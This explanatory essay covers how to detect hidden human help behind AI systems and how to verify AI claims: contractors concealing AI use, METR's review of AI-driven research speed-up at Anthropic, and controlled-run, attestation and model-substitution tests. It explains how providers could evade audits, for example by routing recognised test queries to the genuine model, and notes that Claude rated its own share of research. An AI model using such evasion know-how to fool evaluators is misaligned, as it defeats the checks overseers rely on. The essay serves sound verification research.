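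Spending on computing best distinguishes AI from hidden people, whose main cost is wages. But an animation studio rents many computers anyway to turn its drawings into finished pictures, so an outsider has to compare its spending with that of similar studios. The team could also run Prometheus on its parent company's machines, and the studio's accounts would then show nothing unusual.

### Contractors who used AI to do human work

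People have tried a modest version of the Mechanical Turk scheme. OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors, hired through other firms, to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to help improve its models. It wants human judgments, and the contractors are not allowed to use AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for using it. One told him, "I just needed a little boost".

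Other contractors review the work and look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI such as too many dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. An internal document forbids them to use AI-detection programs, which it calls unreliable. It also tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell suspects which clues they found, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

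This advice is sensible because relying on a single clue would implicate many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and that a clue appears in the work of 60% of them and 5% of the rest. Anyone relying on that clue would accuse 60 users and 45 honest workers, so more than 40% of the accusations would be wrong. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but this doesn't show how often that answer is right.

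A careful cheat could wait before submitting and remove the dashes. If the job is only to choose the better of two answers, there is no writing style to examine. Cox spoke to another contractor who sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, so an odd set of ratings may come from a bored person rather than a machine. The reviewers have probably caught mainly careless users, and nobody knows how many others there are.

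### What METR saw inside Anthropic

AI companies don't hide that they have AI, but outsiders can't see how good their unreleased models are or how much of the work on the next models these already do. People and models do this work together, so either could be the reason for a run of better models.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI, examined this question from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's figures on training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

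METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
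|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that adds other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with the judgement. The judgement covers only *well-specified* tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A model that improves twice as fast on such tasks may not improve twice as fast at deciding which experiment to run next.

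Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

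Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival could use a list of what had worked. But the company also chose what the public could check, and it had already published a milder figure than its own data suggested. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just under two, cited one indicator that implied 1.97, and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

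### Why METR credited AI

METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

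This public evidence is too limited to support a figure like 80%. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

She does offer a way to check whether the claim is plausible, which is to estimate how much AI would have to help each researcher. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good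 ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so she estimates that doubling the rate of progress now would take the equivalent of perhaps 10 times as much labour.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her estimate is very rough and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment by METR with early-2025 tools, software developers believed that AI was making them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. The result shows that feeling faster is poor evidence of being faster, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong, since those tools were much weaker than today's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying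 on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computing for experiments once its researchers could program more of them. He uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

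labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research computing, so that progress doubles. Without the AI, progress would be only 2^0.45, or 1.37, times the old rate, so AI seems responsible for 63% of the gain. Without the extra computing, it would be 2^0.55, or 1.46, times the old rate, so computing seems responsible for 54%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. The disagreement between 80% and less than 50% is therefore partly about how to divide a joint effect, and even complete data from Anthropic would not settle that part.

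### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working entirely without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator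 on more than 90% of it.

Anthropic thus relied on Claude to rate its own role, which it could overstate or understate. Work records may also omit a conversation in which a researcher had the main idea. The rise from under 1% to 26% is harder to dismiss, since a constant bias in the ratings would affect both figures. But a task can also move up a level because people have stopped checking the work closely.

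The two figures don't conflict, because the 26% is the share of the work that Claude led, while METR's 80% is a share of the speed-up. But leading 26% of the work could not by itself double the speed. If Claude did that part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the effect would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still led, which is possible if it collaborates on nearly all of it.

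### What outsiders could have learned without inside data

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that dates from 2024, that anyone could have noticed the speed-up in Anthropic's public models. On the ordinary public index, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public data were more ambiguous. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

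Neither reading identifies the cause. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score across all companies began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time *reasoning models* appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research. nostalgebraist points out that this earlier speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and suggests that Anthropic's came from the same change in training methods a year later. If that change was as likely to produce a doubling as help from AI, the doubling doesn't favour either explanation.

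Outsiders could use later public models to tell the two explanations apart. A single change in training should raise the rate of progress once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the AI improves, unless something else holds the research back. Outsiders would get this evidence late because a company's staff can use a model for months before anyone else sees it.

ChatGPT users could not have learned from its answers that some of the contractors who helped train it had used AI. OpenAI could have learned more from the contractors' written comments, since the same odd phrases might appear in thousands of them. The most useful clue was how long each task took, which only someone with the work records could see.

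An outsider could estimate what 50 people at the Omega Team's studio can produce, because many other studios make films without a secret AI. Someone watching Anthropic has no such comparison, since nobody knows how fast it would have progressed without Claude. Suppose the outsider starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the studio has an undisclosed AI far beyond the public ones, and judges its output to be 200 times more probable if it has one than if it doesn't. Her odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. That would justify finding out who owns the studio and how much computing it buys, although there would still be a five in six chance that the explanation is contractors, a stock of old films or a clever use of public AI.

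## Test conditions that rule out a hidden team

METR judged Anthropic's unreleased models from the company's records, without running them. An examiner can do better with a *controlled run*, a test in which she, not the developer, operates the system and can cut off human help to see whether it still works. She usually needs several precautions because each excludes a different kind of help.

### New problems and short deadlines

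Using new problems that only a small trusted group has seen rules out stored answers and overnight preparation. For First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system that retained data. They also tried the problems on several public models, with no data retained, and discarded two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work.

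A short deadline limits live help only if the examiner knows how long people would need. Each contributor estimated this in a statement written before the test. The sixth problem, for example, had taken two mathematicians four to five months. The right specialist can need less time than these estimates. The first problem had taken its authors several days, but one referee thought that an expert in certain earlier papers could solve it in a few hours. If so, a company with that expert on call could have met the systems' 24-hour deadline. An examiner should set the deadline shorter than the time the fastest specialist she can imagine would need.

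### Running the machine without its owner

When a developer operates its own system, its staff can suggest ideas or pick the best answer. First Proof prevented this by using rented computers that accepted incoming connections only from the organisers' operator, so the teams that had built the harnesses could not log in to help.

The harnesses could still send data out, because they had to call AI models and download papers. In principle, a harness could have sent a problem to a mathematician and fetched her answer a few hours later. But the organisers published the code, so a team that tried this would have left evidence for anyone to find. The AI models still ran on their owners' computers, which was a more serious gap.

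Web search is another way for human work to reach a system during a test, since it can return other people's published work, including anything posted while the test is running. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch, including GPT-6 Astra, had web search on.

An examiner can close all these gaps if she can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. She loads them onto her own computer, disconnects the network and types in the problems. Nobody can then contribute to the answers while the model runs. If she downloaded the weights before anyone wrote the problems, nobody can have put the answers into the file either. The model may still draw on human work it absorbed in training, which may include most of the ideas in a proof. For example, a system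 running offline could still have adapted Schwartz's published argument about Möbius bands if the model had already learned it.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) included an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download, for the first time. The model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, ran in a harness called Humanize and was "self-served", so it did not depend on Moonshot's servers. It cost about $2,000 and solved none of the ten problems, according to First Proof, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. In this test, at least, the system that would have been easiest to isolate from its developer was also the weakest.

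### How many tasks to check

Suppose the bank that wants to buy the tax service gets a copy of the software and runs it offline. If the service is really a composite, the questions that used to go to people will now fail. Let h be the share of questions that need people. The chance that n randomly chosen questions all succeed without them is

(1 − h)^n

This is the same formula as for a customer timing the answers, but the bank doesn't need to time them, because missing help results in a wrong answer. With h = 0.2 and n = 20, the chance is about 1.2%.

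Rarer help requires many more checks. To bring the chance of a perfect record below 5%, the bank needs roughly 3/h questions:

| Share of questions that need people | Questions required |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the bank chooses questions at random from those it expects to receive. If the owner supplies them, he can leave out the difficult ones. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the bank asks five questions on each of four topics, and the machine can answer either all the questions on a topic or none of them, the bank has made only four independent checks. The chance of a perfect record is then 0.8^4, or 41%.

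The last assumption is that the machine always fails when help is missing. If it can answer 30% of the hard questions by itself, as in the earlier tax service example, it fails on only 14% of all questions. Its chance of answering all twenty questions correctly rises to 0.86^20, or about 5%.

Demanding a perfect record is also unfair to an honest owner. A fully automated service that is right 98% of the time has only a 67% chance of answering all twenty questions correctly. The bank could instead ask 100 questions and set a pass mark of 95. The automated service would then pass about 98% of the time. A machine that was right only 84% of the time without help from its lawyers would pass fewer than one in a thousand tests.

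### Logs, commitments and repeat runs

If the owner won't hand over a copy, the examiner can ask for full logs of the prompts, the machine's intermediate work and its outputs. A complete log would show any hints, repeated attempts and selection by people. But a company can edit a log afterwards, as one reader suggested IBM could have done with Deep Blue's.

A *commitment* makes later editing detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters in such a way that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. IBM could have published the hash of each game's log as soon as the game ended and kept the log secret until after the match. Kasparov could then have hashed the log he received and compared the two strings.

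A developer can also publish the hash of its program and settings before seeing the problems. If it later shows both to an examiner, she can check them against the hash to confirm that nobody has adjusted them to fit the problems. For a very short file, such as a one-word answer, the developer should add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash every likely answer and see which one matched.

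A commitment shows that a log has not changed, but it does not show that the log was accurate to begin with. The hash of a log that omitted a telephone call to a grandmaster would look as good as the hash of a complete log. A summary is even weaker evidence, because nobody can rerun it. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling its compressed summaries of the model's work on ten problems "reasoning traces".

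Other people can repeat the run if they have the program and a full log, but they shouldn't expect identical text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services with their own copies of two small open-weight models, with every system set to choose the most probable next token. Across 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in how the computers did the arithmetic. Independent examiners should therefore compare success rates on new problems.

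Repeating the test rules out help that the developer arranged for one occasion, such as the engineers who allegedly stood by during Nate's demonstrations. If the machine still runs on the company's servers, people could help every time, but the company would need to keep them permanently available and could not easily tell which customers were examiners.

A repeat test is less convincing if the developer runs it after the answers are published. *Continual Graph Memory* describes such a test of the team's own harness, Ansatz, on the third-batch problems. The team kept the harness offline, but a second language model graded the results against the published answers without reviewing the proofs, whereas First Proof had used expert referees.

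### Hardware that certifies a program

Hardware can help when a developer wants to keep its weights secret and the examiner doesn't trust the developer's logs. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), this *remote attestation* proves to someone who cannot inspect the machine that the expected program is running.

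*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for testing AI models this way. The examiner loads encrypted questions and scoring code into the sealed area, and the developer loads an encrypted model. Neither sees the other's files. The hardware runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, code and questions, and the result goes into a public register. The design would also let a customer question the model later and receive a signature linking the reply to the model that earned the score. In a text exchange, this would expose a person who typed the reply or edited it after the machine finished.

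The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, but newer graphics chips can provide a sealed area themselves. Cai and colleagues found that the protection on one of these chips reduced a small model's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. However, large models need many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the technology did not yet support several graphics processors together.

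Certification shows which program ran, but a program with network access could forward a hard question to a person, such as a lawyer, and still produce a valid signature. The examiner therefore has to inspect the code around the model or block the program's connections. The weights can stay secret, since they cannot open a connection by themselves.

She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the sealed area and whether the list of approved programs is up to date. In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues relied on Amazon. They suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This protects a secret model less, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose it.

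### Checking which model a provider serves

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of detecting when a provider charges for an expensive AI model but secretly answers with a cheaper one. The customer again sees only the replies and has to work out what produced them.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a provider and to a reference copy of the advertised model, then checked whether replies from the two sources differed more than replies from the same source. With about ten replies per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting an altered model was 77%. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the replies from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. A provider may have changed the model to add a feature or made a mistake in its settings, so a difference doesn't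 prove dishonesty.

Cai and colleagues showed how a provider could evade such tests. It might use a *quantised* model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The classifiers they trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When a quantised model supplied only 20% of the replies, the test by Gao and colleagues detected it about as often as it raised false alarms. A provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also warns that providers could do this with specially constructed queries.

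Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to detect occasional substitution without accusing providers who merely use different settings. They run a copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it would find each reply:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the reply's tokens. For each token, s is its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution at that point. If a reply's total surprise is 45, the expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is 5, then z is 3.

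Providers may also use different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how varied a model's word choice is. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole set of replies balance around zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than the researchers would expect from the advertised model under a range of legitimate settings.

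The test flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of trials. Its chance of detecting a substitute depended heavily on which model the provider used. These are the results for services advertising the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B, when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
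| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Under the same allowance for honest settings, adapted versions of the tests from Gao and colleagues and from the 2025 rank-based paper never detected the previous version from the outside provider. In at least 79% of trials, API-TAIL also raised a false alarm by flagging a provider that openly added its own instructions to customers' prompts.

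Other researchers have tested models that nobody outside the developer can download. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers, each offering eight models. The researchers compared the replies with a library of known models' typical responses, and 11 of the 24 services failed this check. Replies from two services sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tried the method on services whose models they knew, it missed 5% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of the services that supplied the advertised model.

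Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate how often a provider substitutes another model for the one it advertises. They ask for random numbers or coin tosses, because each model favours some answers over others. For pairs of models that differed enough, when a substitute answered 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. If the substitute was in their library of models, they could estimate its share of requests to within about four percentage points.

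The customer at the text window can't use coin tosses to get a similar estimate of how often people answer, because a company would send those to its machine and save its people for hard tax questions.

All these tests also depend on a reference copy of an advertised model, which an examiner can question as often as she likes to learn how it normally replies. She has no such reference for a company's hidden staff, who may change from week to week and use AI themselves, or for an undisclosed machine working without them. For a closed model, researchers use the official service as the reference, so if people were secretly helping there, the reference would include their influence.

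If the company claims to use a downloadable model, identity tests might reveal people who write their own replies, because the model could assign their wording a low probability. These tests would be much less likely to reveal someone who only chooses among the model's attempts, since the model would have generated every word. The examiner would still need a controlled run to rule out that kind of help.

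### What an evaluation should report

Even a well-run test is hard to interpret if its report gives only the score. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao criticised the evidence from AI's successes in mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and how much people guided the work. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

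Adamczewski and Bloom avoid most of these problems by giving five AI models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. They also report the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other models solved none. They acknowledge that these conditions cannot show how much of a solution came from existing work.

Every evaluation should say who operated the system, how many attempts it made, who selected among them, and which tools and hints it had. First Proof's October record is much more informative on these points than OpenAI's account of its own attempts in February:

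| | OpenAI, February | First Proof, October |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's staff | Organisers |
| Attempts | For some problems, "a few" | One run per system, with published logs |
| Selection | People, for some problems | No human selection |
| Tools | ChatGPT for checking and formatting | Published code, with web search for three systems |
| Hints | Suggestions to retry some strategies | None |

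Government evaluators disclose other conditions that affect a score. A report on Kimi K3 from NIST, the American standards agency, describes tests of hacking ability by American and British evaluators. According to the report, they measured the maximum capability of closed American models by switching off safeguards that are on in the public versions. They ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. Their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than for other models because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

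The report should also state the cost, since a system can score higher by making more attempts. In October, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra's. No person chose among ProofCouncil's drafts, so its nine solutions still count as automated, but a customer who paid for a single query to Astra should expect closer to seven.
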